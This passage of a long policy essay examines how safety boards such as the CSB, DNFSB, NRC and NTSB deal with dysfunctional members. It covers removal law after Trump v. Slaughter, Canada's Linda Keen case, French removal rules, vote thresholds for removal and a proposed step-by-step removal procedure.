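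Rosenberg resigned at the end of May 2014 and testified at a congressional hearing in June. After a second hearing in March 2015, members of both parties called for Moure-Eraso to resign. The White House intervened, and he left in April, two months before his term was due to end. The CSB then put senior staff on leave, and Rosenberg's former colleagues told her the atmosphere had become relaxed and open. But a year later, the board still had no permanent general counsel or head of recommendations.

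Rosenberg was a party to the dispute, and her article gives Moure-Eraso's side only briefly. The magazine disclosed that one of its editors was her brother-in-law. But other members and staff had also complained to Congress and the Environmental Protection Agency's inspector general, and Republicans and Democrats agreed on the need for a resignation, which is rare.

### The dispute over abolishing the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board

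In 2017 the DNFSB's chairman, Sean Sullivan, proposed that the Trump administration abolish the board. Members may honestly believe that a board has outlived its purpose, and they can argue for closing it without neglecting their duty, as long as they keep doing the board's work while it still exists.

The board's voting record is the best evidence on that question. The board can impose a reporting requirement, a demand for information that the Secretary of Energy must answer. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the DNFSB's Implementation of Its Governing Legislation* (2018) found that the board approved eight of 13 staff reports containing such demands in the 2016 financial year and two of five in 2017. Two members usually opposed the demands and two supported them. The fifth generally voted in favour in 2016 but routinely abstained in 2017, so most proposals failed that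 year.

One of the two opponents argued that the board should interpret its power narrowly, and the other argued that the demands were an undue burden on the Department of Energy. This was dissent, even though it weakened the board. The abstentions are more troubling because, on an evenly divided board, they had the same effect as votes against, but the member didn't have to defend them. The fall in the number of proposals may matter more than the fall in approvals, because staff may have stopped proposing demands that they expected the board to reject.

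Sullivan resigned in February 2018. That month the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board hired the National Academy of Public Administration, an independent non-profit organisation, to review it. A speaker at one of the board's public meetings stressed that the board had done so on its own initiative. The choice of reviewer seems to have been sound, because the reviewers criticised the board frankly.

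Two reviews in 2018 reached different conclusions about the harm. In May, the inspector general's auditors found low morale and a lack of collegiality but no specific instance in which either had affected the board's mission. In November, the National Academy of Public Administration's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board Organizational Assessment* (2018) concluded that the board had recently underperformed. It cited a large drop in the board's letters, reports and recommendations, and a widespread view that its dealings with the Department of Energy had never been worse. Fewer letters could mean fewer hazards, but that is unlikely given the ageing facilities and plans to modernise nuclear weapons that the academy also noted.

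Meanwhile, in May 2018, the department had issued Order 140.1, which obstructed the board's access to information and narrowed the definition of the "public" whose safety the board protects. The board was badly placed to resist because its members barely cooperated.

Replacing the members might not have been enough. The academy noted that three earlier public reports had described similar dysfunction under different members. *Assessment of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board Workforce and Culture* (O'Hara and Darmory, 2014) was one early review. The academy's first recommendation was still to refresh the membership, but it also advised the board to define its members' roles and appoint an executive director.

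Progress was slow. The academy returned to work with members and staff (National Academy of Public Administration, 2019), but morale was still poor in November 2019, according to ExchangeMonitor's *DNFSB Still Faces Morale Troubles, Communications Challenges, Inspector General Says* (2019). By the time the GAO, Congress's auditor, looked again in 2025, the board had dealt with all but a few of its outside reviewers' recommendations but was short of members, according to ExchangeMonitor's *DNFSB makes agency fixes, but needs members, GAO finds* (2025).

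### Remedies, from mildest to most severe

The mildest remedy is to write down members' duties to each other. In the late 1990s, NRC commissioners were unhappy with how an earlier chairman, Shirley Jackson, controlled staff papers, and changed their procedures so that every commissioner would receive the papers promptly and in full. In September 2011, Jaczko's office nevertheless told staff to send him drafts first, according to the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform. His colleagues could cite the rule, but nobody enforced it. A board could make its secretary responsible for sending each paper to all members at the same time. A majority can also use a written code against a dissenter, for example by banning members from speaking to staff or reporters without permission. Any such code should therefore protect votes, written dissents and requests for information.

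Mediation is worth trying when the main problem is temper or mistrust. Daley urged the five NRC commissioners to find a third party they all trusted, according to Beyond Nuclear's *White House urges NRC Commissioners to resolve differences* (2011). His advice evidently did not save Jaczko's chairmanship. The DNFSB's work with the academy was more sustained, though morale did not recover quickly. A mediator can do harm by treating a disagreement about safety as a clash of personalities and pressing the dissenter to compromise. Mediators should deal with how members share information and treat each other, and leave the safety question to a vote.

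Moving powers from the chair to the full board deals with the problem more directly, but it can leave no one accountable for running the agency. In 1980, after the Three Mile Island accident, the government strengthened the NRC chairman because studies had found this problem there. Former president Jimmy Carter told Bell's investigators that his plan did not allow the chairman to withhold or delay the staff's proposals. A sensible division would leave daily management and emergencies to the chair and give the full board control over its papers and agenda. At the CSB, a rule that any two members could put an item on a public agenda would have forced a debate on the safety case. But a majority could use a transfer of powers to strip a dissenting chair of staff and a public platform, so each member should keep independent access to both.

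An inspector general's inquiry can establish facts that colleagues only allege. Bell's first report was valuable because it separated what Jaczko had done lawfully from what he had concealed. Bell's second report came out only after Jaczko had announced his resignation. Politicians can also use inquiries to wear a member down. Two House Republicans requested the first inquiry, and Markey wanted the NRC to hire an outside investigator for the second. An inspector should investigate a member's conduct rather than votes, and publish the member's reply with the findings.

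Public censure worked faster when both parties supported it. Moure-Eraso left within weeks of the bipartisan call for his resignation. Jaczko's four colleagues criticised him before Congress in December 2011, but he had White House support and stayed in office until the following year. Censure is also the easiest remedy for a hostile politician to abuse. At the Yucca Mountain hearing, Democrat Henry Waxman complained that the committee's Republican staff had interviewed witnesses without Democrats present while accusing Jaczko of withholding information. A legislature could require votes from both parties to formally censure a board member.

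Replacing Jaczko as chairman would have suited his case well, because most of the complaints concerned powers that only the chairman had, and he could have kept voting against licences as an ordinary commissioner. But demotion can also be used to punish a chair for being strict, a risk that Linda Keen's case in Canada illustrates. Rosenberg suggested limiting the CSB's chair to a two-year term that the president could extend. The president could then change the chair regularly without accusing anyone, though the chair would be more dependent on the president.

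Non-renewal is slower, though it would have ended Moure-Eraso's service only two months later than his resignation did. Waiting is reasonable near the end of a term but a poor choice with four years left. A president can also use non-renewal to punish a dissenter without saying so. Kristine Svinicki, one of the four who complained about Jaczko, was seeking another term when he left, and Senator James Inhofe called her a whistleblower who deserved to be confirmed again. If the Senate had rejected her because of the complaint, later commissioners would have had good reason to keep quiet.

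Requesting a resignation, which the member may refuse, is the last step before formal removal. By Rosenberg's account, this brought a quick improvement at the CSB. But a private request requires no findings and gives the member no chance to reply, so a president can use it against a member merely for casting an inconvenient vote. The president should make the request in writing, state the conduct behind it and allow the member to publish both the letter and a response.

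## When a US president may remove a member

For most of the past century, a president could dismiss a member of a board such as the NRC only for one of a few reasons set by law. On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ended that rule for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, in *Trump v. Slaughter*. The Court's reasoning probably applies to most federal safety boards as well.

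### The three grounds for removal

Congress first listed "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office" as grounds for removal in 1887, for the commissioners who regulated the railways. It later used the same words for the FTC, the NRC, the CSB and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates plane crashes and other transport accidents.

The statutes do not define these terms. In ordinary usage, inefficiency means running an office wastefully or incompetently. Neglect of duty means failing to do what the law requires, such as never voting on licence applications. Malfeasance means wrongdoing in office, such as taking a bribe from a plant operator. Casting a vote the president dislikes is none of these, though a president might claim that a commissioner who keeps asking for more tests is inefficient.

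Courts had few chances to settle such cases because presidents rarely used the grounds. According to a history cited by the dissenting justices in *Slaughter*, the first presidential removal for cause took place under President Taft, who took office 22 years after Congress wrote the list. Presidents had easier options, such as demoting a chair or waiting for a term to end. Jaczko, for example, resigned from the NRC, so President Obama never had to prove neglect or malfeasance.

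### Humphrey's Executor

President Franklin Roosevelt tested the rule in 1933. He wanted to replace William Humphrey, a conservative FTC commissioner who had called the agency a "bureaucracy gone insane", with someone who supported the New Deal. Humphrey refused to resign, so Roosevelt dismissed him in a one-line letter that gave no cause. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and his executor sued for his unpaid salary.

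In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously against Roosevelt. Nine years earlier, in *Myers v. United States*, it had upheld President Wilson's dismissal of a postmaster without the Senate's consent. The justices reasoned that the FTC, unlike a postmaster, acted partly like a legislature, by filling in the details of a law, and partly like a court, by deciding cases. They concluded that it exercised none of the president's executive power, so Congress could limit his power to remove its members.

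The justices also made the practical point that someone who keeps a job only while another person is pleased with them "cannot be depended upon to maintain an attitude of independence". Congress later created dozens of agencies with similar protection, including the NRC in 1974.

### Trump v. Slaughter

In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them that their continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and did not accuse them of any of the listed grounds for removal. Slaughter sued, and a trial judge ordered her reinstatement because *Humphrey's Executor* concerned the same agency and the same statutory wording. The Supreme Court reversed that decision six to three.

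Chief Justice Roberts began his majority opinion with the Constitution, which gives "the executive Power" to one president. Because a president cannot carry out every law alone, other officials do so on the president's behalf. Roberts reasoned that these officials use the president's power, and that the president can answer to voters for their actions only with the power to dismiss them. He found support in a 1789 debate, when the first Congress deleted a clause that would have granted the president power to remove the head of the foreign affairs department. Members who wanted the deletion thought the president already had this power and that the clause would make it look as if Congress had granted it.

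Roberts then concluded for the majority that the FTC uses executive power when it makes rules that bind companies, decides cases against them and sues them in federal court, and that the list of grounds for removal was therefore unconstitutional. He overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*, except for its observation that an agency which "exercises no part of the executive power" need not be under the president's control.

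Justice Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, pointed out that impeachment is the only means of removal the Constitution expressly provides. Alexander Hamilton had told voters in the 1780s that the Senate's consent would be necessary "to displace as well as to appoint" officials. Sotomayor also thought the majority had misread the 1789 debate in Congress, which was about whether the president could remove officials without Congress's permission and left open whether Congress could limit that power. Since 1887, Congress and more than a dozen presidents had set up agencies whose members had removal protections, and she thought the two elected branches were better placed than judges to weigh accountability against impartiality.

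Each side had trouble defining the limits of its principle. Roberts asked what would prevent Congress from protecting the head of the EPA or most of the Department of Justice from removal. Sotomayor replied that this had not happened in nearly a century, and that courts could step in if Congress stopped a president from doing the job. Roberts declined to say how far executive power extends. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia University, told the ABA Journal that some of the majority's language was exceptionally broad and might give the president direct control over nearly all federal employees.

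Justice Gorsuch agreed with the majority but worried about the result. Congress had given these agencies power to write rules and judge disputes, perhaps because it expected them to be independent of the president. The president now controls those powers too. If Congress passes a bill to take those powers back, the president can veto it, and overriding a veto requires a two-thirds vote in both houses.

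### The Federal Reserve exception

On the same day, the justices upheld, by five votes to four, the law that allows the president to remove a governor of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, only for cause, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026). President Trump had tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, one of the governors, over allegations that she committed mortgage fraud before taking office. The justices also held that the president must give a governor notice and a hearing before removal. Cook kept her post while her case continued.

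The exception rests on the history of the early United States, which had two national banks that were partly outside the president's control. The majority treated the Federal Reserve as following in their tradition. Roberts referred to a national "tradition of central banking protected from political interference" (quoted in Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Allows Federal Reserve Governor To Remain In Office*, 2026).

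No safety board has a comparable historical predecessor. A reactor meltdown may do as much damage as a badly set interest rate, but the majority's test depends on how far back an institution's history goes rather than the danger it guards against. Sotomayor asked why only monetary policy should deserve this protection, and the majority had no answer based on the harm political pressure could do.

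*Trump v. Cook* also left the meaning of "cause" largely unsettled. The majority wrote that it "need not fully demarcate the contours of 'cause' today", Semafor reported. Even a Federal Reserve governor whose protection is constitutional therefore cannot be sure what would justify dismissal.

### The dismissals of Christopher Hanson and Alvin Brown

President Trump began dismissing members of safety boards a year before *Slaughter*. In June 2025, NRC commissioner Christopher Hanson, who had about four years left in his term, received a two-line email that ended his service and gave no cause.

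The NRC could still act because four members remained, one more than its quorum. But commissioners voting on reactor licences had just seen a colleague dismissed without explanation. It is almost impossible to tell whether the dismissal changed any vote, since a commissioner who gives way to pressure is unlikely to record it.

A month earlier, on 5 May 2025, Trump had dismissed Alvin Brown, the NTSB's vice-chair. Democracy Forward, the legal group representing Brown, reported in its *Brown v Trump amended complaint* (2025) that Trump gave no explanation and that Brown immediately lost access to his office, equipment and staff. The Senate had confirmed Brown by voice vote for a term ending on 31 December 2026, the group reported. Brown asked a court to put him back on the board.

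Brown first argued that the president had none of the three grounds for removing him. He added a claim of race discrimination after the Supreme Court let Trump dismiss several officials with similar protection while their cases continued, according to Bloomberg Government's *Fired Black Board Members Push for Constitutional Accountability*. Trump had also dismissed Robert Primus from the Surface Transportation Board, which regulates the business side of freight railways, and Primus added the same claim. According to Fortune (2025), Brown said the president had removed Black commissioners across the government and left others in place. The White House said Trump was well within his rights.

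Brown lost *Brown v. Trump* at the end of October 2026. According to Krumins, Price and Abufarha (2026), the judge held that NTSB members wielded executive power, so after *Slaughter* Congress could not protect them from removal. The discrimination claim failed because the removal did not openly treat Brown differently on the basis of race. The judge dismissed one of his two counts in a way that lets him try again. He had two months of his term left, so even a successful appeal could hardly return him to work.

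These cases were part of a wider campaign. Trump has dismissed dozens of officials whom Congress had protected from removal without cause, and members of at least eight agencies have sued, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026).

### What the ruling means for each safety board

The NRC will almost certainly lose its protection against removal. It writes binding rules, licenses reactors and can order an operator to shut one down, powers that closely resemble the FTC's. The majority said it was not ruling on officials who were not before it, so it has not expressly struck down the NRC's removal clause, but a dismissed commissioner would struggle to explain why the same reasoning should not apply. The dissenters expected the NRC to become a purely executive agency, along with the Federal Energy Regulatory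 Commission and the Consumer Product Safety Commission.

Boards that investigate accidents have a better argument for protection from removal. Roberts cited an earlier case that contrasted the power to sue with powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which may only help Congress make laws. A CSB report on the cause of a refinery fire fits that description well because it does not bind the refinery.

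The decision in Brown's case weakens this argument, because the NTSB also spends most of its time investigating accidents and making recommendations. But the NTSB also hears appeals from pilots who have lost their licences, and the majority called deciding individual cases an executive activity. The CSB doesn't decide individual cases, so its protection may be more likely to survive if the ruling depended on those appeals. However, Congress told the CSB to write rules requiring companies to report accidental releases, and the majority also considers making rules for private companies executive. A court could strike down the CSB's protection because of that small part of its work.

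The president's power to remove members may not matter much at the CSB for now, because both members' terms are about to end and the president can replace them without dismissing anyone.

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) advises a government department rather than regulating companies, so little of its work fits Roberts's description of executive power as carrying out a law "against private parties". But the section of law that created the board lists no grounds for removing its members. Gorsuch noted that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, also had no written protection, and that people generally treated its members as protected anyway. A dismissed DNFSB member would now have to persuade a court that the law implies a protection it doesn't state, and that the board exercises no executive power.

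The NRC appoints the members of the reactor safeguards committee, and the majority did not decide whether a president can directly remove officials whom an agency appointed. The answer may make little practical difference for the committee, because a president who wants a member gone can press the commissioners to remove that member and dismiss any commissioner who refuses.

| Question | Position in late 2026 |
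|---|---|
| Can Congress protect FTC commissioners from removal at will? | No, under *Trump v. Slaughter* |
| Can it protect Federal Reserve governors? | Yes, under *Trump v. Cook* |
| Can it protect NTSB members? | No, according to one trial court |
| Can it protect NRC commissioners? | Almost certainly not, though *Slaughter* did not decide it directly |
| Can it protect members of the CSB or DNFSB? | Not settled by *Slaughter* |
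| Can a president directly remove officials whom an agency appointed? | Not settled by *Slaughter* |
| What counts as cause at the Federal Reserve? | Mostly undefined |

If a court strikes down a law's removal clause, it may also have to decide what happens to the rest of the law. In earlier cases the Supreme Court removed only the clause and left the agency with all its powers. Opponents of that approach could argue that Congress would never have given those powers to an agency under the president's control. If a court accepted this argument for the NRC, it might have to take away the commission's power to license reactors, which would cause far more disruption than the dismissal of a member.

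If Congress wants an investigator who is better protected from removal, it could create one that serves Congress itself. Roberts accepted that Congress may establish independent agencies "to assist it with its functions". Such a chemical accident board could publish the causes of accidents and suggest laws, but another agency should write the rules for companies. The board's members would depend more on Congress, which can also put pressure on investigators.

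### Whether at-will removal makes accidents more likely

In *The End of NRC Independence and the Future of Nuclear Safety* (The Regulatory Review, 2026), law professors Arden Rowell and Jud Mathews argue that nuclear accidents are now more likely than before *Slaughter*, unless others do more to compensate. They say the NRC was already struggling to assess new reactor designs and adapt to new laws, and is now less able to resist a president who wants licences quickly. The easiest course for its commissioners would be to approve applications without enough scrutiny.

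They add that many companies have relied on the NRC for so long that they have lost the training and habits needed to analyse risks themselves. If so, weaker regulation would remove a check that the companies could not immediately replace.

Researchers will not be able to test this prediction soon using accident records. Suppose that 100 reactors each have a one in 10,000 chance of a serious accident every year, so that the country can expect one accident a century. If the ruling doubled the risk, the chance of ten years without an accident would fall only from 90% to 82%, so a decade without one would be almost no evidence of whether the risk had changed. Researchers could learn more by checking whether commissioners overrule their staff's safety advice more often, and whether inspectors find more faults in newly licensed plants.

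Defenders of the ruling base their case on who should hold power and do not claim that it will reduce accidents. Caruso (2026), in *Supreme Court rules for presidential removal power in Trump v. Slaughter*, argued that officials protected from removal could set policy and decide disputes affecting millions of people "with no meaningful check on their power". The majority similarly thought that voters should know whom to blame when officials use power badly. On this view, voters should be able to hold a president responsible at the next election for loosening reactor rules, which they cannot do with a protected commissioner.

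Caruso overstates how free the commissioners were. Courts could overturn their decisions, the president chose their chair and influenced their budget, and they served limited terms. The majority made the subtler point that officials who are independent of the president may become more obedient to Congress. A senator with a reactor in their state can also pressure the NRC, and fewer voters will notice than when the president does it.

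At-will removal might occasionally improve safety. Moure-Eraso stayed at the CSB for years while its backlog grew and its staff left. A president who could have dismissed him without a legal fight might have acted sooner. But a president with that power could just as quickly dismiss a commissioner who is right about a dangerous valve.

Rowell and Mathews make the stronger case that at-will removal would push the NRC towards too little caution, but not about how large that risk is. Voters are unlikely to punish a president for a weak safety review whose harm may not appear for decades. Their argument is strongest when a president openly wants faster licensing, as the current one does. Under a president who wanted stricter rules, at-will removal might push the NRC towards too much caution.

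### Protections that remain

Dismissed commissioners probably cannot get their jobs back, but the NRC must still by law find "reasonable assurance of adequate protection to public health and safety" before it licenses a reactor. A president can dismiss commissioners who refuse to approve an application, but cannot lawfully order their successors to skip that finding. Rowell and Mathews warn against commissioners giving a president what they think he wants before he asks. If commissioners record the evidence behind each vote, presidential pressure is easier to spot and a court has more to examine.

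People harmed by an unlawful licence can challenge it. Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), judges have had to decide for themselves what a statute means instead of accepting an agency's reasonable interpretation. This prevents a president from using the NRC to stretch the word "adequate" very far. It helps less with technical judgements. A judge can tell whether the commissioners ignored a required study, but probably not whether they should have trusted its estimate of how fast a pipe corrodes. Court cases also usually begin after a licence is issued, when the company may already be building.

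The Senate still has to confirm new commissioners, which gives it some leverage because the NRC needs three members for a quorum. If a president dismisses three of the five commissioners, the remaining two cannot license anything until the Senate confirms a third. But a president who dismisses only the two members of the other party still has a quorum of three from the president's own party. The party cap and staggered terms now depend mostly on the president's restraint. The FTC had only two commissioners left, both Republicans, when *Slaughter* was decided.

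Congress could make this harder by requiring a supermajority vote, which the Congressional Research Service lists as an option. If a licence needed two thirds of the members voting, three loyal commissioners could still approve it after the president had dismissed the other two. Requiring four votes would prevent this. Since no more than three commissioners may belong to one party, at least one of the four votes would have to come from outside the president's party.

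A four-vote rule would also make vacancies more damaging. If each seat is filled 80% of the time, independently of the others, the NRC would have fewer than four members 26% of the time, compared with 6% for fewer than three. Congress could limit the damage by requiring four votes only for new reactor designs, where a mistake could spread to many plants, and an ordinary majority for everything else. Congress would still need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

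Congressional committees can act without a new law. They can question commissioners in public, ask why they rejected staff advice and invite a dismissed member to testify. Rowell and Mathews think hearings could draw attention to how the NRC is doing its job. Hearings work best when the president's opponents control at least one chamber, because the president's own party has less reason to embarrass him. A committee could reduce that problem by agreeing in advance to hold a hearing after every dismissal, whoever is president.

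Insurers have a more direct interest in preventing accidents. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires reactor operators to buy private insurance and contribute to a shared pool. Rowell and Mathews expect insurers to raise premiums substantially, especially for companies that cannot show careful risk analysis. That could reward a cautious operator even if the NRC requires less caution. But insurers have little accident history to help them price coverage for a new type of reactor. The Act also limits what operators must pay after a disaster, so their premiums do not reflect the full harm to people living nearby.

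## Writing a removal procedure: grounds, votes, hearings and replacement

The *Slaughter* ruling limits how far Congress can protect members of US federal boards from removal, but other countries, US states and AI companies can still write their own rules. Drafters first have to decide who can remove a member. This could be the government, the other members, a court, the people who elected or nominated the member, or an outside trust. Canada gives this power to the government, which in 2008 demoted the head of its nuclear regulator after a dispute about restarting a reactor.

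### Linda Keen and the Chalk River reactor

Linda Keen joined the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission in November 2000, after more than 20 years in senior public service jobs, and became its president two months later. The commission licensed Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company, to run a reactor at Chalk River, Ontario, which made isotopes that hospitals use to diagnose and treat patients. The licence required AECL to connect two cooling pumps to an emergency power supply. In November 2007, during a routine shutdown, AECL confirmed that it had not done so, according to the Federal Court of Canada's *Reasons for Judgment and Judgment* (2009).

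On 27 November, AECL proposed restarting with one pump connected. The commission replied that this would need a licence change, a hearing and evidence that the reactor would be safe. AECL dropped the idea on 2 December and returned to it on 7 December. The next day, a Saturday, the natural resources minister, Gary Lunn, asked Keen to hold a hearing immediately and approve a restart. She told him the commission could hold one quickly once AECL applied. AECL said it could send the necessary information by 13 December.

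On 10 December the government drew up a directive requiring the commission to consider the health of patients who needed the isotopes. Keen received it at 11 the next morning. That afternoon the government introduced a bill in the House of Commons to let the reactor run for 120 days regardless of its licence conditions. The bill became law on 12 December, a day before AECL's paperwork was due.

On 27 December Lunn wrote to Keen that the events had cast doubt on her judgement and that he might recommend ending her presidency. He gave her two weeks to respond. She sent an eight-page letter and a 27-page account of the events, pointed out that he had not accused her of personal misconduct, and asked for an independent review. Lunn did not reply. On 15 January 2008 the cabinet ended her presidency, on the grounds that she had failed to deal with the crisis in time and had lost its confidence.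 She remained a member on about the same salary.

The government had good reason to worry about patients, and a regulator should weigh harm to them against the risk of an accident. Keen held that the law required strict adherence to the licence, according to World Nuclear News' *Fallout from isotope crisis hits top regulator*. But Parliament had already allowed the reactor to restart a month before she lost the presidency, so demoting her did nothing for the supply of isotopes, though it showed later presidents that they could lose the post over an unwelcome decision.

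She also left the commission after her demotion, giving up her seat in September 2008. CTV News reported that she wrote that people would suspect any decision she made of bias while she was suing the government. A demoted chair still has a vote but may find it very hard to use.

### Serving at pleasure or during good behaviour

In Canada, the government can remove officials who serve "at pleasure" without cause, but it needs cause to remove those who serve "during good behaviour". Officials serve at pleasure unless a law or their appointment document says otherwise. The nuclear safety law expressly protects members' seats but not the presidency.

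Keen argued that her roles as member and president were too closely connected for only one to be secure. The judge disagreed, relying on a 1987 decision about the vice-chairman of an immigration appeal board, because the law governing that board had nearly identical wording. Keen's appointment document also distinguished the two roles, giving her membership during good behaviour and the presidency "during Our Pleasure".

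She testified that officials had told her during interviews that the presidency was protected too. The officials did not remember saying so, and one interviewer's notes did not mention it. The judge found too little evidence of any such promise and added that it would not have bound the government anyway. Anyone offered the chair of a safety board should therefore get the removal terms in writing.

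In Canada, the government must give even an official who serves at pleasure notice and a chance to respond before removal, and the judge held that Lunn's letter had done this. The cabinet stated in its order that it had "carefully considered" Keen's reply. The court could not investigate whether that was true, so the right to reply offers little protection if the cabinet has already decided.

The Federal Court of Canada found that the process would have been unfair if Keen had held the presidency "during good behaviour", because the government had not adequately explained what she had done wrong and had held no independent inquiry. Her letter adequately answered any suggestion of bad behaviour. The absence of that phrase from the law therefore probably decided the case. A legislature that wants a board's chair to be secure should protect the person's position as chair as well as their seat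 on the board.

The ruling came in April 2009, nearly 15 months after her demotion. By then she had left the commission and was no longer asking to be reinstated as president.

### How France lets colleagues remove a member

In France, under the Sénat's *Proposition de loi portant statut général des autorités administratives indépendantes* (2017), the adopted text of a law on 26 independent authorities, including the nuclear safety authority, a member's term cannot normally be revoked. The other members can end it only for a serious breach of legal duties or a permanent incapacity.

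The chair or a third of the members must propose the removal. The accused member then has at least a week to respond. The other members discuss the case and vote by secret ballot without the accused member present, and three quarters of them must agree to the removal. The removal then takes the same legal form as the appointment, which for the nuclear authority is a presidential decree. The law has no provision for a president's refusal to sign.

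This would have protected Keen much better. Lunn would have had to persuade Keen's colleagues that she had seriously breached her duties, and most of them had presumably supported the commission's approach to the reactor. The rule is weaker against a hostile majority because it does not require an independent investigation and allows only a week, half the time Lunn gave Keen.

Some of the legal duties could also be used against dissenters. Members may not take personal public positions that harm the authority's work, and they must keep its deliberations secret. A member who warned journalists about a cracked reactor vessel might break both rules. A country copying the French system should exempt public safety warnings and written dissents but still protect secrets such as security plans.

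In France, a new member who holds an incompatible outside job has 30 days to give it up. If the member does nothing, the chair declares that he or she has resigned. This works well for conflicts that are easy to verify, because no one has to prove bad intent or win a vote.

### Removal by courts, voters and trusts

Courts are the most independent option for removing a member, but they are usually slow. In Delaware, where Anthropic and OpenAI are incorporated, a court can remove a company director who has been convicted of a felony connected with the job or been found in an earlier case to have been disloyal to the company. The court must also find that the director acted in bad faith and that removal is necessary to prevent irreparable harm to the company. It would be very hard to remove a director this way for never reading the safety reports. A safety board could instead use a small standing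 tribunal with broader grounds for removal and a deadline for its decisions.

Voters can remove some officials through a recall election. Californians removed Governor Gray Davis this way in 2003, and under the state's constitution no one can challenge a recall for lacking a good enough reason. Recall suits an elected board that decides how much risk is acceptable, because voters can reasonably change their minds about that. It is a poor way to remove members of a technical board, since a well-funded operator could pay for a campaign against a member who closed its plant.

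Members nominated by groups need a different rule. A French decree on commissions, published by the industrial safety institute Ineris (2006), provides for replacing members who lose the status for which they were chosen. For example, a trade union's delegate who leaves the union would lose the seat. Successors are chosen in the same way and serve the rest of the term. This rule is narrower than a power of recall, because the union cannot use it to remove a delegate merely for how they voted.

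The rules could also let a town or union recall a delegate who never reports back, since that delegate is failing to represent the group. But a town that depends on an oil terminal for jobs might use this power to recall someone for exposing a fault there. One compromise would be to allow recall for failing to attend or report back, after a public meeting at which the delegate can speak, and to leave disagreements over votes until the term ends.

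An outside trust can also hold the power to remove board members, as Anthropic's does over the directors it elects, but someone must be able to remove a bad trustee too. Meta's Oversight Board at least involves two groups in removals, a committee of its members and separate trustees.

For most safety boards, it seems best for an independent investigator to establish the facts, the member's colleagues to vote on removal, and a court to hear any appeal. The government that appointed the member could complain but would have no vote.

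### Counting the votes

Supermajority rules have odd effects on small boards. The table shows how many votes it takes to remove a member when the accused cannot vote and does not count towards the total.

| Board size | Other members | Simple majority | Two thirds | Three quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 7 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| 9 | 8 | 5 | 6 | 6 |

On a five-member board, all three rules require the same three votes, so calling the threshold a supermajority adds no protection. Three members from one party could remove either of the other two. Requiring four votes would prevent this, but then all four colleagues must agree, so a single ally could save a member who takes bribes.

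On a seven-member board, a two-thirds vote of the other six members takes four votes, so the accused member needs three allies to block removal. A three-quarters requirement rounds up to five votes, so two allies are enough.

The rule must also state whether the accused member counts towards the total. On a five-member board, two thirds of the whole board is four votes, while two thirds of the other members is three. If the accused member cannot vote, a drafter who writes "two thirds of the members" may accidentally let one ally of that member block removal.

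Vacancies also complicate removal votes. If a five-member board has one empty seat, only three members can vote on removing a fourth, so a rule that requires four votes makes removal impossible. If three seats are empty, as on the US Chemical Safety Board, a rule based on a share of the other members would let one member remove the other. A sensible rule would send the case to an outside tribunal whenever fewer than three colleagues are available to vote.

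I would therefore avoid relying on the vote alone on a five-member board.

Three votes out of four can be enough if an independent investigator has first found that the misconduct took place. On boards of seven or nine, three quarters of the other members is a reasonable threshold.

### Replacing many members at once

An appointing authority can also replace nearly half a board at once. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity advises the US government on biological research that others could misuse. CIDRAP's *Wholesale roster change coming for US biosecurity board* reports that in July 2014 NIH, the research funder that runs the board, told 11 of the 23 voting members that it was replacing them. Those 11 were the last of the original members from 2005.

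A Sunday night email told the departing members that NIH had approved their replacements and that this "may come as welcome news!", Begley and Morgan reported for Reuters. NIH explained that advisory committees routinely rotate their members and that it had already renewed these members' terms several times. That is a fair reason to replace people after nine years, but not to replace so many at once.

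Critics suspected another motive. Richard Ebright, a Rutgers University biologist who was not on the board, said the aim was to end the board's review of gain-of-function research on potential pandemic pathogens, according to Lincoln Daily News. Such research can make a virus more infectious or deadly. Current and former members told Reuters that their responsibilities had shrunk and their meetings had been cancelled. According to CIDRAP, the board had not met since November 2012, which its head blamed mainly on delays in writing a national policy on risky research.

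Later events do not fit Ebright's prediction well. According to the NSABB, the government paused funding for some of this research in October 2014 and asked the board to advise on the research's risks and benefits. NSABB's *Meeting Minutes* (2014) record that the board met that month with 12 regular voting members and some ad hoc ones. But the government may have changed its plans after that summer's laboratory accidents, so the new assignment does not prove what NIH intended in July.

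NIH could have avoided much of the suspicion by replacing about four members a year over three years. Doing so would have brought in new people while keeping members who remembered earlier decisions.

The Department of Homeland Security's AI Safety and Security Board, an advisory body that included the heads of several AI companies, ended in 2025, a year after the department set it up. No statute required the board, so it could end without a vote in Congress. The biosecurity board is better protected because a statute requires it, according to NIH's *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB)*. It still went almost two years without meeting.

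A government can reorganise an oversight board without removing its members. When France merged its nuclear safety authority with its radiation protection institute, the law let the authority's members serve out their terms on the new body (Journal officiel, *Loi n° 2024-450 du 21/05/24 relative à l'organisation de la gouvernance*, 2024). Other governments could copy that clause. They could also require published reasons whenever more than a third of a board's members lose their seats within a year, and three months' notice before closing a board so that it can publish its unfinished work.

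### A model procedure, step by step

The following procedure is for a board of five to nine members. The time limits are suggestions, and a board could shorten them when no one disputes the facts.

| Step | Time allowed | Days since complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Screen the complaint | 10 days | 10 |
| Investigate | 90 days | 100 |
| Let the member reply | 30 days | 130 |
| Vote | 14 days | 144 |
| Publish reasons | 7 days | 151 |
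| File an appeal | 21 days | 172 |
| Decide the appeal | 60 days | 232 |

The procedure starts with a closed list of grounds, meaning that no one can add to it during a dispute. It could include:

- missing more than a third of meetings in a year without good reason
- repeatedly failing to vote by the board's deadlines
- hiding a conflict of interest
- withholding or altering papers meant for other members
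- punishing staff who raise safety concerns
- taking a bribe or committing another serious crime connected with the job
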